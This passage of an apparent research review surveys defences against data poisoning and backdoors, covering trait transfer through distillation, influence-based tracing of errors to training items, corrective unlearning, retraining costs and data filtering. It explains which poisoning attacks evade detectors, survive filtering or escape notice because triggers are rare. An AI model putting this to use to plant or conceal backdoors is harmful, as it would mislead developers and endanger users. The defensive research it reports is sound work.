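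But the information about the bias is in the data. Tang and colleagues counted how often a biased teacher used each number, then made new lists with the same frequencies in random order. These lists kept 40% to 92% of the effect for their smallest models and 5% to 36% for a larger family. A developer with lists from an unbiased copy of the teacher could compare the frequencies, even though no single number is suspicious.

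Hu and colleagues search for the instruction that would make the original model most likely to write the data. They show that, in theory, the teacher's real instruction fits best. The average error for a candidate instruction s is a constant plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's outputs under the real instruction s* and under s, which is zero only when the two output distributions are the same. In practice, their method identified the animal in 18 of 20 runs. When they diluted the data with unrelated numbers, the method began to identify the animal at about the same level of dilution at which the student began to prefer it. The method was less reliable when the teacher's preference came from a direct change to its internal activity instead of an instruction. It also describes the trait without identifying which items carry it.

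Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, look for the trait in the student instead. They fine-tune copies of one model on several datasets from the same teacher and look for a parameter change that is nearly the same in every copy. The method always returns some direction of change, even if there is no hidden trait, so a person has to exaggerate that change in the model and check how it behaves.

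Most of this research concerns harmless preferences in small fine-tuning experiments. But Draganov and colleagues report poisoning that survives data filtering, and they recommend examining the trained model as well as the data.

### Whether hidden pollution is easier to repair

Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) reply in *Pick your Poison* that an attacker has to compromise between avoiding detection and avoiding repair, because planting more poisoned items makes a backdoor harder to remove but easier to detect. They argue that earlier studies overestimated the threat by testing detection and repair separately.

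The repair method continues training the model on a small set of trusted images, pushing its internal representations away from their old values while preserving its accuracy. In tests with six published attacks on image classifiers, it repaired every backdoored model, and accuracy fell by at most 2%. The trusted set contained 500 images for CIFAR-10 (1% of the dataset) and about 32,000 for ImageNet (2.5%).

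This is good evidence that the number of planted items involves a trade-off for these attacks. It is weaker evidence that the best-hidden kinds of pollution are the easiest to repair, because testing that requires comparing different kinds of attack instead of different amounts of the same one. All six attacks were older than the defences, so the attacks' designers had no chance to adapt to them. The six did not include Narcissus, which most detectors miss at 25 images, or false statements in text. Lukas and Kerschbaum define detection as noticing that a model has a backdoor, but a developer who notices one may still be unable to find the items that caused it.

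The trade-off disappears if the attacker controls the model's parameters. Lukas and Kerschbaum built such an attack and found it harder to detect and remove than data poisoning.

### Hard in principle and hard in practice

Some pollution is hard to detect in principle because the evidence isn't in the dataset. Only a record of where the heron photographs came from could show whether someone planted the logo. The 100 true reports about a drug could be the same if the drug really did harm half its users. If every document about a solvent gives the same wrong boiling point, comparing the documents won't expose the error, but measuring the boiling point will. A better algorithm can't replace this outside information, though a developer may be able to get it from a trusted older copy, a reference work or an experiment.

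Warped images, faint noise, rare triggers and the number lists are hard to detect only in practice, because they leave traces that a suitable method can find. ASSET found most of the Narcissus images that other detectors missed. Hu and colleagues recovered the hidden preference, but they had the model that generated the data. Each of these successes depends on an assumption that may not hold for new attacks, so detecting known attacks does not guarantee that a method will detect new ones.

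However, developers may not need complete detection, because a backdoor can fail once enough of the documents that create it are removed. These proofs don't rule out finding that many for a particular attack, so the case against relying on detectors has to rest mainly on their measured failures.

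## Tracing a model's errors back to the data that caused them

The detectors described so far search for polluted items before anyone knows what harm those items do. A developer can also start from a wrong output and look for the training items that caused it, however harmless they look. For example, a model trained without the 100 accurate but unrepresentative drug reports described earlier would no longer treat the drug as dangerous, which would show that the reports caused the error.

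The direct approach is to remove some training items, retrain the model, and check whether the error is gone. But even 20 items have more than a million possible subsets, so a practical method needs a way to narrow down which items to remove.

### Removing suspects and checking the errors

KARMA, the repair system that Cao and colleagues presented in 2018, narrows the search by assuming that similar training items have similar effects. With a spam filter, it works as follows:

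1. Users report emails that the filter misclassified. An administrator checks the reports, discards false ones, and adds some correctly classified emails to form a test collection.
2. KARMA groups the confirmed errors by the features they share, such as words.
3. For each group, it finds the training email that has the most features in common with the group's centre. This email is the seed of a cluster.
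4. It adds the next most similar training emails to the cluster, makes a copy of the filter forget the cluster, and measures the copy's accuracy on the test collection.
5. Accuracy rises while the cluster takes in polluted emails and falls once it takes in clean ones, so KARMA stops at the first peak. If accuracy falls from the start, it treats the cluster as clean.
6. KARMA works through the rest of the training set in the same way, removes each cluster whose removal improves accuracy, and starts again with the repaired filter. It stops when the accuracy is good enough or no further removal helps.

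In normal use, the administrator would inspect the suspect emails before removing them for good.

Cao and colleagues tested KARMA against 95 attacks on a spam filter with 465,661 training emails. Dishonest workers mislabelled emails in 45 of the attacks, and an attacker sent spam full of ordinary words in the other 50. The attacks polluted between 0.5% and 30% of the training set. KARMA found a median of 99.2% of the polluted emails and never less than 98.0%, and the filter's accuracy returned to within one percentage point of its original level. In a separate test on a detector of malicious JavaScript, KARMA found 98.9% of 15,520 polluted items.

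According to the paper, KARMA reduces manual work to 3% of the training set when 1% of the emails are polluted. That figure assumes the administrator checks a test collection equal to 2% of the training set and the polluted 1%, but no false alarms. KARMA flagged a median of 9.2% of the clean emails, which at 1% pollution would be about 42,000 clean emails alongside 4,600 polluted ones. The administrator would have to read about 12% of the training set, including the test collection. That is still an eightfold saving, but the paper claims more than thirtyfold. Some of the false alarms may be useful, because the original dataset already contained errors.

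The experiment also assumed that users would report every error. Cao and colleagues ran the filter on 5% of the dataset, held out from training, and treated every misclassified email as a report. When they used only a tenth of the errors from one attack as reports, recall fell from 98.2% to 83.2%. Three rounds of reporting and repair brought it back to 98.2%.

The reports were much more useful for finding the polluted emails than for correcting the filter directly. When Cao and colleagues simply added the reported emails to the training set with the right labels, the filter's accuracy stayed below 70%, compared with more than 90% for an unpolluted one.

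### Errors that nobody reports

Cao and colleagues argue that if the polluted items KARMA misses cause no errors that users notice, "their harm may be little". This is reasonable for the attacks they tested. The mislabelling attacks reduced the filter's accuracy to between 15% and 51%, so users could hardly overlook the errors. Once accuracy had returned to normal, the few remaining polluted emails had no measurable effect.

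The argument fails for a backdoor, because people who use the model without the trigger will have no error to report, and the attacker, who knows the trigger, won't report it. KARMA removes a cluster only if this improves accuracy on the test collection. If that collection contains no triggered input, the backdoor won't affect the measured accuracy, so it won't lead KARMA to remove the poisoned items.

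Users can also overlook a visible error. Most people recognise spam, but someone who asks a chatbot for a boiling point usually doesn't know the answer. In the earlier credit-rating example, the company with the false rating benefits from it, so it has no reason to complain.

Some symptoms do become visible. *Δ-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a permission system that grants administrator access to an unknown user, and suggests that developers monitor for unusual behaviour or hire people to attack the model and provoke errors. These measures make the developer more likely to see a backdoor work, but if the trigger is rare, the first visible symptom may still be a successful attack.

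### Estimating influence without retraining

KARMA tests groups of items by removing them. Influence functions, which come from statistics, instead estimate what removing a single item would do. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, applied them to machine learning because retraining once for every item would take far too long. For a training item z and a test example z_test, their estimate is

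L(z_test, θ₋z) − L(z_test, θ) ≈ (1/n) ∇L(z_test, θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ).

The left side is the change in the loss on the test example if the developer removed z and retrained. θ stands for the model's current parameters, θ₋z for the parameters after retraining without z, and n for the number of training items. On the right, the gradient ∇L(z, θ) is the direction in which the loss on z rises fastest. Removing z tends to move the parameters that way, because training no longer reduces the loss on z. The matrix H contains the average second derivatives of the training loss, which measure how sharply that loss curves in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, converts the gradient into an estimated shift in the parameters, with less movement in directions where the loss curves more sharply. Multiplying by ∇L(z_test, θ)ᵀ then converts this shift into a change in the loss on the test example.

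To trace an error, the developer pairs the input with the model's wrong answer. A large positive result then means that the model would be less likely to give that answer had it been trained without z.

Suppose a model with one parameter, θ, estimates a boiling point by averaging ten readings. Nine are 80 degrees and a false one is 100, so θ is 82. If the loss on a reading z is ½(θ − z)², then H is 1 and the gradient for the false reading is 82 − 100 = −18. Dividing by ten gives an estimated shift of −1.8 degrees if the developer removes that reading, close to the actual shift of −2. Removing one of the correct readings would raise θ by only about 0.2 degrees, so the false reading stands out.

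For a model with a million parameters, H has a trillion entries. Koh and Liang avoid writing it out by estimating the product of H⁻¹ and the test example's gradient once, then multiplying the result by each training item's gradient. Scoring every item this way takes about as much computation as a few passes through the dataset, compared with n separate training runs. In a simple classifier of handwritten digits, their estimates closely matched the changes they measured by retraining.

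The formula assumes that training has found the one set of parameters with the lowest loss, which is generally untrue of neural networks. Koh and Liang report that the scores can still be useful for these networks, but later tests on poisoned data are less encouraging. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) sampled 5,000 clean instruction examples for a language model and turned 5% of them into backdoor examples. Gradient-based methods did poorly at tracing a triggered output back to the poisoned examples, because the poisoned and clean examples were very similar. The paper's own method, which uses the model's internal representations, ranked nearly all the poisoned examples above the clean ones.

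Redundant items cause a further problem that better approximations can't solve. Suppose 600 documents teach the same backdoor and 250 would be enough. Removing any one of them changes almost nothing, so even a perfect estimate of its individual effect would be close to zero. KARMA avoids this by removing similar items together. According to *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026), a method that Shan and colleagues published in 2022 also groups candidate files, by their estimated influence, and then rules out the groups unconnected to the bad output.

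### One affected image

Li and colleagues found that influence scores alone often fail to separate poisoned images from clean ones, because many clean images also score highly. Their method, Δ-Influence, looks at how the scores change when the test image changes. Suppose a stop sign with a small sticker makes a model answer "speed limit". The developer scores every training image for its influence on that answer. The developer then makes several altered copies of the test image, each with a random different label and a change such as blurring or rotation, and calculates the scores again. For training image i and alteration gⱼ, the change is

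ΔInfl(i, j) = Infl(i, gⱼ(z_test)) − Infl(i, z_test).

A poisoned training image supports the link between the sticker and "speed limit", so its score drops when an alteration breaks that link. Some clean images' scores also drop sharply under one alteration, but few do so under all of them. Δ-Influence therefore flags an image only if its score falls by more than a set amount under nearly every alteration.

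Li and colleagues tested Δ-Influence on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset of the same size, with three attacks. One adds a visible patch to an image, another adds a faint pattern across the image, and the third, Witches' Brew, makes faint changes to correctly labelled images. The table compares Δ-Influence with activation clustering, which doesn't need an observed error to start from.

| Dataset and attack | Poisoned images | Δ-Influence: recall | Δ-Influence: precision | Activation clustering: recall | Activation clustering: precision |
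|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, visible patch | 500 | 99.1% | 17.6% | 94.9% | 2.2% |
| CIFAR-10, faint pattern | 500 | 100% | 13.3% | 99.1% | 2.2% |
| CIFAR-10, Witches' Brew | 500 | 19.4% | 3.3% | 93.4% | 2.1% |
| CIFAR-100, visible patch | 350 | 96.9% | 37.3% | 96.3% | 1.6% |
| CIFAR-100, faint pattern | 125 | 100% | 2.9% | 100% | 0.6% |
| CIFAR-100, Witches' Brew | 125 | 62.4% | 2.1% | 55.2% | 0.3% |

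Retraining without the images flagged by Δ-Influence left the attack success rate below 5% in all six tests. The next-best methods, activation clustering and a plain influence score, achieved this in three. Δ-Influence also discarded far less clean data. Judging by recall and precision in the CIFAR-10 patch test, it wrongly flagged about 2,300 images, while activation clustering wrongly flagged about 21,000, more than 40% of the dataset.

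The Witches' Brew result on CIFAR-10 shows that recall can be a poor measure of a repair. Removing the 19.4% of poisoned images that Δ-Influence found, along with its false alarms, stopped the attack completely. When Li and colleagues instead removed only the other 80.6%, the attack still worked every time. But they had to remove nearly all the poisoned images to stop the faint pattern attack. Finding 20% of the poisoned items can therefore be ample or useless, depending on the attack and on which items are found.

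Tracing can also work better from a wrong output than from a known polluted item. When Li and colleagues traced influence from a poisoned Witches' Brew training image in CIFAR-10, recall fell to 8.4% and the attack survived. In a patch test on larger photographs, tracing from five affected images instead of one raised precision from 49% to 67%, but using ten gave almost no further gain.

Δ-Influence works without a description of the attack, but Li and colleagues tuned its thresholds on a validation set to balance detection against false alarms. A developer with no confirmed poisoned items would find it hard to tune them this way.

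### Polluted summaries

In *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, Thota and Nilizadeh (2026) applied influence scores to language models that summarise articles. They polluted 5% to 20% of the fine-tuning examples in one of four ways: reversing a summary's emotional tone, adding toxic language, changing a fact, or adding a demographic bias. The resulting models produced corrupted summaries without a trigger. After training on summaries with reversed tone, one model described the survivors of a deadly earthquake as enjoying outdoor camping.

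Their method first scores each fine-tuning example for its average influence on 1,000 clean documents and keeps the top 20%. Other programs then check these candidates for the expected kinds of damage. For example, one compares the emotional tone of a summary with that of its article, and another checks whether the article supports the summary's facts. The method flags any example that fails a check.

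At 10% pollution, the paper reports precision of 86% to 96% and recall of 84% to 94%, depending on the model and the attack. The recall figures are probably too high. For BART-Large and reversed tone, the reported recall is 93%, but only 86% of the polluted examples were in the top 20%, and the checks can't recover the rest. If the 93% is the share of polluted candidates that the checks caught, the overall recall was 0.86 × 0.93, or about 80%. The same calculation gives about 60% to 80% for the other models and attacks.

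To repair the model, Thota and Nilizadeh used gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training by adjusting the parameters to raise the loss on the flagged examples. The process stops early if the quality of summaries on clean documents falls below 95% of its original level. On average, this removed 85.3% of the polluted behaviour and hardly affected a standard measure of summary quality.

Calculating the influence scores took 14 minutes and unlearning another 14. Retraining without the flagged examples took 18 minutes and removed all of the polluted behaviour. Both repairs need the scores, so unlearning saved only four minutes and gave a worse result. The saving is larger for bigger language models, for which the paper reports that unlearning takes about eight minutes and retraining several hours. The paper doesn't explain how retraining could remove all of the polluted behaviour if the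 search had missed a fifth or more of the polluted examples. The missed examples may have been harmless, or the retraining test may have used a complete list of the polluted examples.

Thota and Nilizadeh also tested an attacker who spreads the polluted examples evenly across high, medium and low influence. Recall fell from 90.4% to 73.8%, but the share of polluted behaviour removed fell only from 90.5% to 89.2%. This supports Cao and colleagues' idea that missed examples may do little harm, at least when the harm appears in ordinary use.

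A backdoor would be a harder test because the influence scores measure each example's effect on clean documents, and an example that teaches the model to respond to a rare phrase may hardly affect those. The method also needs clean documents and checks that match the type of pollution. If a developer has no clean documents, the paper suggests using examples with low influence, but calculating influence requires clean documents.

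### When one document in 10,000 is polluted

Most of these experiments polluted between 0.25% and 30% of the data, compared with 0.01% in the running example. At KARMA's median false-positive rate, a search of that example's 10 million documents would wrongly flag about 920,000 clean ones. The best summarisation result, with the corrected recall of 80%, implies a false-positive rate of about 0.5%. At that rate, a search would flag about 47,000 clean documents and 800 polluted ones, a precision of less than 2%. Li and colleagues found that unlearning by gradient ascent damages a model's accuracy when the deletion set contains many clean items, so a developer couldn't safely use that method to unlearn the flagged documents.

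The summarisation tests also varied the size of the dataset while keeping the polluted share fixed. At 10% pollution, 30,000 examples include 3,000 polluted ones, three times as many as in the whole running example, so these tests don't show whether influence scores can pick out a few hundred documents among millions. The formula also assumes that the parameters minimise the loss on the dataset under investigation. A finished chatbot's parameters no longer minimise the loss on its original training text, because later training has changed them.

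A specific symptom can make the search much easier. If a user reports that a model produces gibberish after a strange phrase, the developer can search the training text for that phrase without calculating any influence scores. This works less well if the trigger also occurs in harmless documents. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) tests tracing on a language model whose trigger works only in certain contexts. The training data also includes clean examples that contain the same trigger and the correct answer. The paper finds that tracing's success depends on how the developer measures the unwanted behaviour, for instance by the model's score for the wrong answer or its loss on a trusted correct one. In its tests with noisy data, different tracing methods worked best with different measures.

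Without such a shortcut, the developer must score every document. Thota and Nilizadeh needed about three hours to score at most 30,000 examples with their larger language models, which had up to 13 billion parameters. At 10,000 examples an hour, 10 million documents would take 1,000 hours on one graphics processor, and 10 billion would take a million hours. A large company could spread that work over thousands of processors after a serious incident, but not after every complaint, and a larger model would need more computation. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) trains one copy of the model towards the output in question and another away from it, then compares the two copies' losses on the training data. This takes less computation than calculating a gradient for each document, but the developer still has to run both copies on every document.

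These scores are all estimates, so the developer still has to remove the suspected documents and check that the error disappears. KARMA could do this many times because a spam filter can unlearn emails quickly. Even so, its search took a median of 6.2 times as long as training the filter. With a large language model, each check by retraining would cost about as much as building the model again. A cheap and reliable unlearning method would therefore help developers find the cause of an error as well as repair it.

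## The argument for repairing the model instead of the dataset

Machine unlearning began as a quicker way to get the result of retraining. Cao and Yang proposed it in 2015 to protect privacy, undo attacks and correct mistakes. A member of their laboratory had lent his laptop to a friend, who searched for the quiz show "Jeopardy!". The owner knew exactly which search record the system should forget and deleted it, but his phone kept showing him news about the show.

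Cao and Yang tested unlearning on four systems. They judged it by its speed and by how often the repaired system gave the same answer as a retrained one, even if that answer was wrong.

| System | Retraining | Unlearning | Answers that match retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation system | 4 min 56 s | 45 s | 100% |
| JavaScript malware detector | 1 day 2 hours | 0.99 s | 100% |
| Spam filter for social networks | 30 min | 0.02 s | 99.4% |
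| PDF malware detector | 0.157 s | 0.156 s | 100% |

The PDF detector gained nothing from unlearning because its dataset had only 65 files. Unlearning saves time by not reprocessing the rest of the data, so it helps most when the dataset is large and there are few items to forget. Cao and Yang said that retraining may work better when there is a lot to forget.

They treated finding bad items as a separate problem, and acknowledged that any polluted data left in a system might keep misleading it. Nine years later, Goel and colleagues asked what a developer should do when most of the polluted items remain.

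### Correcting a model from a partial list

As before, let A be the training algorithm, D the full dataset, M = A(D) the trained model and Dₑ the deletion set. Let Dₘ be the set of all polluted items. The deletion set is part of Dₘ, and the discovery share is

α = |Dₑ| / |Dₘ|.

An unlearning method receives M, D and Dₑ, but not Dₘ, and returns a repaired model M′. Goel and colleagues score M′ on two measures:

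- Corrected accuracy is the probability that M′(x) is the right answer when x is an affected input.
- Retained accuracy is the same probability for all other inputs.

With a backdoor, the affected inputs are those that contain the trigger. If annotators have confused two classes, the affected inputs are all those from the two classes. Corrected accuracy is a stricter test than the attack success rate. If an attacker wants the model to label a picture of a truck "bird" and the repaired model answers "frog", the attack has failed, but the answer is still wrong. Retained accuracy shows whether a method has removed the damage by ruining the rest of the model.

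The best result a developer could hope for is A(D \ Dₘ), a model trained without any of the polluted items. Goel and colleagues measure a method by how large α must be for the method's corrected accuracy to come close to this ideal model's accuracy, for example within 90% of it. Only an experimenter has access to α or the ideal model.

Privacy law calls instead for A(D \ Dₑ), the model retrained without the deleted data. If a patient has a hospital delete her record from a diagnostic model, the retrained model may still diagnose her illness because it learned from other patients' records, but she has no claim on those. When a developer deletes a polluted document but similar ones remain, the retrained model learns the same error from them.

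The effect on accuracy differs too. Deleting a correct medical record usually makes a model slightly less accurate, whereas deleting polluted items should make it more accurate, at least on the affected inputs. Some privacy methods push a model towards random answers on the deleted items, which doesn't help a developer who wants correct answers.

### Retraining with some of the pollution removed

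To test retraining, Goel and colleagues put a mark of about three white pixels on 500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images (1%) and gave all 500 the same label. They retrained a small image classifier without a random 10% of the poisoned images, then without 20%, and so on up to 100%, and tested each retrained model on new images with the mark. Retraining brought no improvement when they removed less than 80% of the poisoned images. They found similar trends on CIFAR-100 and with 100 or 1,000 poisoned images. On lymph-node scans, retraining also did poorly until they removed most of the poisoned images.

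They also swapped the labels of half the cats and half the dogs in CIFAR-10. In this test, retraining improved the model steadily as the deletion set grew. They swapped 5,000 labels, ten times the number of images they had poisoned, because swapping fewer had little or no clear effect on how the model classified new images. On CIFAR-100, mislabelling 500 maples and oaks as each other was enough to have a clear effect.

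The two results differ because the clean images contradict the swapped labels but not the backdoor. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images of cats. After the swap, 2,500 have the label "cat" and 2,500 the label "dog". If the developer finds and deletes a share α of the mislabelled cats, the wrongly labelled share of the remaining cats is (1 − α) / (2 − α), which falls with each deletion. Hardly any clean image has the backdoor's white pixels in the same place, so nearly every image with them has the attacker's label, however many the developer deletes.

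| Share of bad images found | Marked images left, all with the attacker's label | Remaining cats with the label "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 500 | 50% |
| 50% | 250 | 33% |
| 80% | 100 | 17% |
| 90% | 50 | 9% |
| 100% | 0 | 0% |

Deleting marked images therefore helps only once too few are left for the model to learn the mark. The share a developer must delete depends on how many the attacker planted, so the 80% in this experiment is not a general threshold. Pan and colleagues found that a visible patch needed more than about 30 images to work even 30% of the time. If the same number applied here, a developer would have to delete 70% of 100 poisoned images, 94% of 500 or 97% of 1,000.

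Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025), in *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, describe the difference in terms of regularity, meaning how much the polluted items resemble one another. They compared random mislabelling (low regularity), a swap between two classes (medium) and a trigger (high). One ship image labelled "horse" teaches the model little beyond a wrong answer for that image. If a developer finds half of these errors and retrains, about half the harm should be gone. With a trigger, a few remaining examples teach the model a rule that it applies to every marked image. Retraining had more sudden failures as regularity increased.

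A second team, Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup (2024), got much the same result for poisoning in *Potion*. They repeated the poisoning tests on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with three amounts of poison and ten discovery shares, and reported corrected accuracy as a percentage of what retraining achieves when the deletion set is complete. Retraining scored 40.7% on average, and a model with no repair scored 18.2%. The average doesn't show how suddenly retraining starts to work. It would be 42.8% if retraining did nothing at discovery shares up to 70% and worked perfectly above that, and 34.6% if the change came after 80%.

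The fourth step of the argument, that removing only the items found does not fix the model, therefore holds for triggers until the developer has found nearly all the poison. For scattered mistakes it is only partly true, because each deletion does some good. These experiments used small image classifiers. Souly and colleagues needed a nearly constant number of documents to create a backdoor, which suggests that language models behave similarly, but they did not test retraining after a partial deletion.

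### Getting a representative sample

Goel and colleagues assume that the deletion set is a random sample of the polluted items. A careful audit of a random part of the dataset would provide such a sample, but it can't find a larger share of the polluted items than the share of the dataset that reviewers read.

To find 10% of the polluted documents in the running example, reviewers would have to check at least a million of the 10 million documents. At two minutes each, that takes about 17 person-years and uncovers 100 polluted documents. If reviewers recognise only half of the polluted documents they read, the work doubles. The workload doesn't depend on how many documents are polluted, so a developer facing 250 polluted documents would also have to check a million to find 25 of them.

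A tenth of CIFAR-10 is 5,000 images, which one person could look through in under five hours at the pace of the students in Liu and colleagues' study. Reaching the same 10% discovery share on web data would take far more work.

Reviewers could more easily find enough examples for a method that needs a fixed number of them, whatever share of the total that is. Even one reviewer in the running example would find a polluted document about every two months. Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup included tests with a single known poisoned image for this reason.

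Detectors and complaints can provide examples faster than a random audit, but those examples aren't a random sample. In the earlier Telltale example, reviewers confirmed about 478 polluted documents in one person-year, a discovery share of 0.48. A random audit would need more than 80 person-years to find as many, even with perfect reviewers. But the 478 would be documents that are easy for the detector to flag, and a repair based on them may miss polluted documents that work differently.

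This matters most if the dataset contains more than one attack. Suppose 750 of the polluted documents teach one backdoor and 250 teach another. An audit of a random 1% of the dataset would find about ten polluted documents, but would have an 8% chance of missing the smaller attack. A user's complaint about the first backdoor would lead the developer to documents from that attack but not the other.

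A biased sample can also be more useful than a random one. In the test where Li and colleagues stopped an attack after finding only a fifth of the poisoned images, their search favoured images with a strong influence on the error, so a random fifth might have been much less effective.

A developer may also be able to get examples from the model itself. Kaneko tested a program that examines a backdoored model and estimates which inputs set off the backdoor. Its labels were good enough to reconstruct moderately complex trigger rules, but reconstructing the rules took more examples than with correct labels, and the number needed grew as the rules became more complicated. Kaneko also warns that access to a model's parameters doesn't by itself provide representative examples of a rare trigger.

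The formal problem also leaves out false alarms, since it assumes that every item in the deletion set is polluted. Goel and colleagues list clean items in the deletion set as a complication for later work. A developer who applied an unlearning method to everything a detector flagged could be trying to unlearn mostly good data.

### What retraining costs

Goel and colleagues also argue that a developer will not want to throw away an expensive model or interrupt a service. In their tests, retraining took 50 minutes, while the unlearning methods took between 2 and 33 minutes.

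Even these savings can be misleading, because some methods need a search for the right settings. The fastest method, Selective Synaptic Dampening, weakens the parameters that matter most to the deletion set. Goel and colleagues tried it with 50 combinations of settings for each test and kept the best. At 1.8 minutes per run, 50 runs take 90 minutes, which is longer than retraining, though a developer could shorten this by reusing some of the calculations. In 2024, Schoepf and colleagues published a quicker way to find the settings. On their faster hardware, the complete method took 11 seconds on CIFAR-10, while retraining took 141 seconds.

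Large language models take far more computation. The estimates below use a common rule of thumb that training requires about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. They also assume that a graphics processor performs 400 trillion useful operations per second and costs $2 an hour. The smaller model has the same size and training data as the models in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a study of filtered training data. The larger one is hypothetical.

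| Model | Training tokens | Operations | Processor-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.9 billion parameters | 550 billion | 2.3 × 10²² | about 16,000 | about $32,000 |
| 200 billion parameters | 10 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | about 8.3 million | about $17 million |

These figures leave out staff, failed runs and the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. On 10,000 processors, the larger model would take about five weeks to retrain. That is too much to repeat every time a reviewer confirms another batch of bad documents. A research group can retrain a model of the smaller size, and O'Brien and colleagues trained several from scratch.

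Retraining doesn't always have to start from the beginning. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on 500 billion tokens of general text, then on 50 billion tokens with more specialised material. If all the pollution were in the second stage, a developer who had saved a copy of the model before that stage could repeat only the final 9% of the training. Repeating only the fine-tuning is faster still, and took Thota and Nilizadeh 18 minutes for their smaller summarisation models.

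A company that regularly trains new models from scratch can also leave the confirmed items out of the next one with almost no extra work. Unlearning then has to protect users only until the next model is ready. But if the company makes the next model by training the old one further, it may still have the damage.

A faster repair saves money on computing and also shortens the time a system is exposed, since, as Cao and Yang point out, it remains open to attack while its replacement is being trained. The developer could switch the model off during those five weeks, but a hospital or bank that relies on it may have no substitute.

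However, the cost of retraining is not enough to justify corrective unlearning. Retraining fails, even if it is free, when the developer has found too little of the poison. If the developer has found enough, retraining works but is expensive, and unlearning only needs to achieve the same result more cheaply, which is the problem Cao and Yang set out to solve.

### Other ways to deal with pollution nobody has found

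The fifth step of the argument is that developers must repair the trained model. This doesn't follow directly from the failure of retraining in these experiments, because the developer left out only items known to be polluted. A developer who can afford to retrain can also leave out anything suspicious. In the running example, discarding everything that Telltale flagged would remove about 0.6% of the dataset and leave too few polluted documents to create the gibberish backdoor.

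**Provenance checks** use records of where each item came from, such as its website, its download date or the person who labelled it. With these records, a developer that finds a few polluted documents can trace many more from the same sources. Suppose the 1,000 polluted documents come from five websites with 200 each. A random audit of 1% of the dataset would find about ten, a discovery share of 0.01. The chance that it finds at least one document from any given site is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. If the developer then deletes everything from the sites where the audit found a polluted document, it removes about 870 polluted documents on average, along with any clean documents on those sites.

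An attacker could avoid this by using a different website for every document, which takes more work. Provenance records also don't help much with an innocent mistake that thousands of reliable sites have copied.

Filtering before training prevents the model from learning the unwanted material at all. O'Brien and colleagues tried to filter out biology that someone could misuse. Their filter first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of keywords. About 92% of documents in the main training text were not flagged and needed no further review. In one version, a small language model then judged some of the flagged documents, which took less than 1% of the computing needed for training. The strictest version discarded every flagged document.

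O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, a form of suppression that disrupts a trained model's internal processing of unwanted text. Both methods greatly reduced the models' ability to answer questions about the unwanted topics and had little effect on their other knowledge. Circuit breaking did slightly better on multiple-choice questions, while filtering did slightly better when the model had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives.

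When they trained the models further, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, even if the new training text was ordinary Wikipedia articles. But the filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of training, about 300 million tokens, on the material that the filter had removed. On this evidence, keeping data out of a model lasts longer than suppressing what it has learned. Filtering also matters for models that anyone can download, because the developer can't repair the copies that other people already have.

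Filtered models could still use the unwanted information when it appeared in their prompt, and circuit breaking reduced this. Combining filtering with circuit breaking gave the best protection overall, but it failed when the model was both trained further and given relevant text in the prompt.

O'Brien and colleagues were removing a topic that a keyword list can recognise, and they could accept discarding more than 8% of the documents to be safe. Polluted documents may not share a topic. A keyword filter could remove every page about vaccines, but it couldn't separate the false pages from the true ones, so the model would be ignorant instead of misinformed. Disguised poison is even harder to filter, as the failed filters in Draganov and colleagues' tests showed. O'Brien and colleagues also compared filtering with suppression, so their experiment can't establish whether filtering would hold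 up longer than a method that actually removed the influence of particular documents.

**Partition-and-vote training** limits the damage from polluted items without looking for them. The developer splits the dataset into many parts, assigning each item based only on its own content, and trains a separate model on each part. The models then vote on the answer to each question. Each item an attacker adds goes into only one part, so it can corrupt at most one model and change at most one vote.

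Suppose 1,000 models classify a picture, and 700 vote "stop sign" and 300 vote "speed limit". Each planted item can at worst move one vote from "stop sign" to "speed limit", which reduces the lead of 400 by two. After 199 planted items, "stop sign" would still lead by at least two votes. The developer can therefore certify that no set of 199 added items, however cleverly designed, could have changed this answer. In general, a lead of g votes is safe against any number of planted items below g / 2.

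The guarantee is hard to provide for language models. To protect an answer against 1,000 planted documents, the lead must exceed 2,000 votes, which requires more than 2,000 models even if they all agree. In the running example, each would learn from about 5,000 documents, far too few for a capable language model, and every answer would require running all of them. The certificate also guarantees only that the planted documents didn't change the answer. The answer can still be wrong because the models are poor or the clean data contains errors.

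Splitting the data also reduces the computation needed for ordinary unlearning, because the developer retrains only the parts that contain deleted items. Goel and colleagues note that this advantage shrinks as the number of deletions grows. The retrained parts still contain any polluted items nobody has found, so without the vote this approach has the same weakness as retraining the whole model.

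Developers can also leave the model unchanged and check its outputs, as Alber and colleagues did with a graph of medical knowledge. Or they can repair the model with data they trust, as Lukas and Kerschbaum did successfully against six older image attacks. This method doesn't require a representative sample of the poison, which is difficult to find.

Corrective unlearning is most clearly useful where these alternatives are weakest, which is when the model is already in service, the developer has confirmed some pollution, the bad items come from many sources that also supply valuable data, and retraining would take too long. Even then, the developer needs a method that works with the sample of bad data it has identified.

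### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows that the undetectable backdoors Goldwasser and a different group of colleagues described in 2022 do not always rule out a defence. The paper compares its approach to handwashing, which removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

The idea comes from a method for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program is supposed to add whole numbers modulo n, like the hours on a clock, but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To find x + y, a user can proceed as follows:

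1. Choose a random number u.
2. Ask the program for x + u and for y − u.
3. Ask the program to add those two answers. The u's cancel, which leaves x + y.
4. Repeat with new random numbers and take the most common result.

The probability that all three calculations in one round are right is about 0.85³, or 61%. Over many rounds, the right answer almost certainly wins the vote. The user never asks the program to add x and y directly, so it doesn't matter if it gets that sum wrong.

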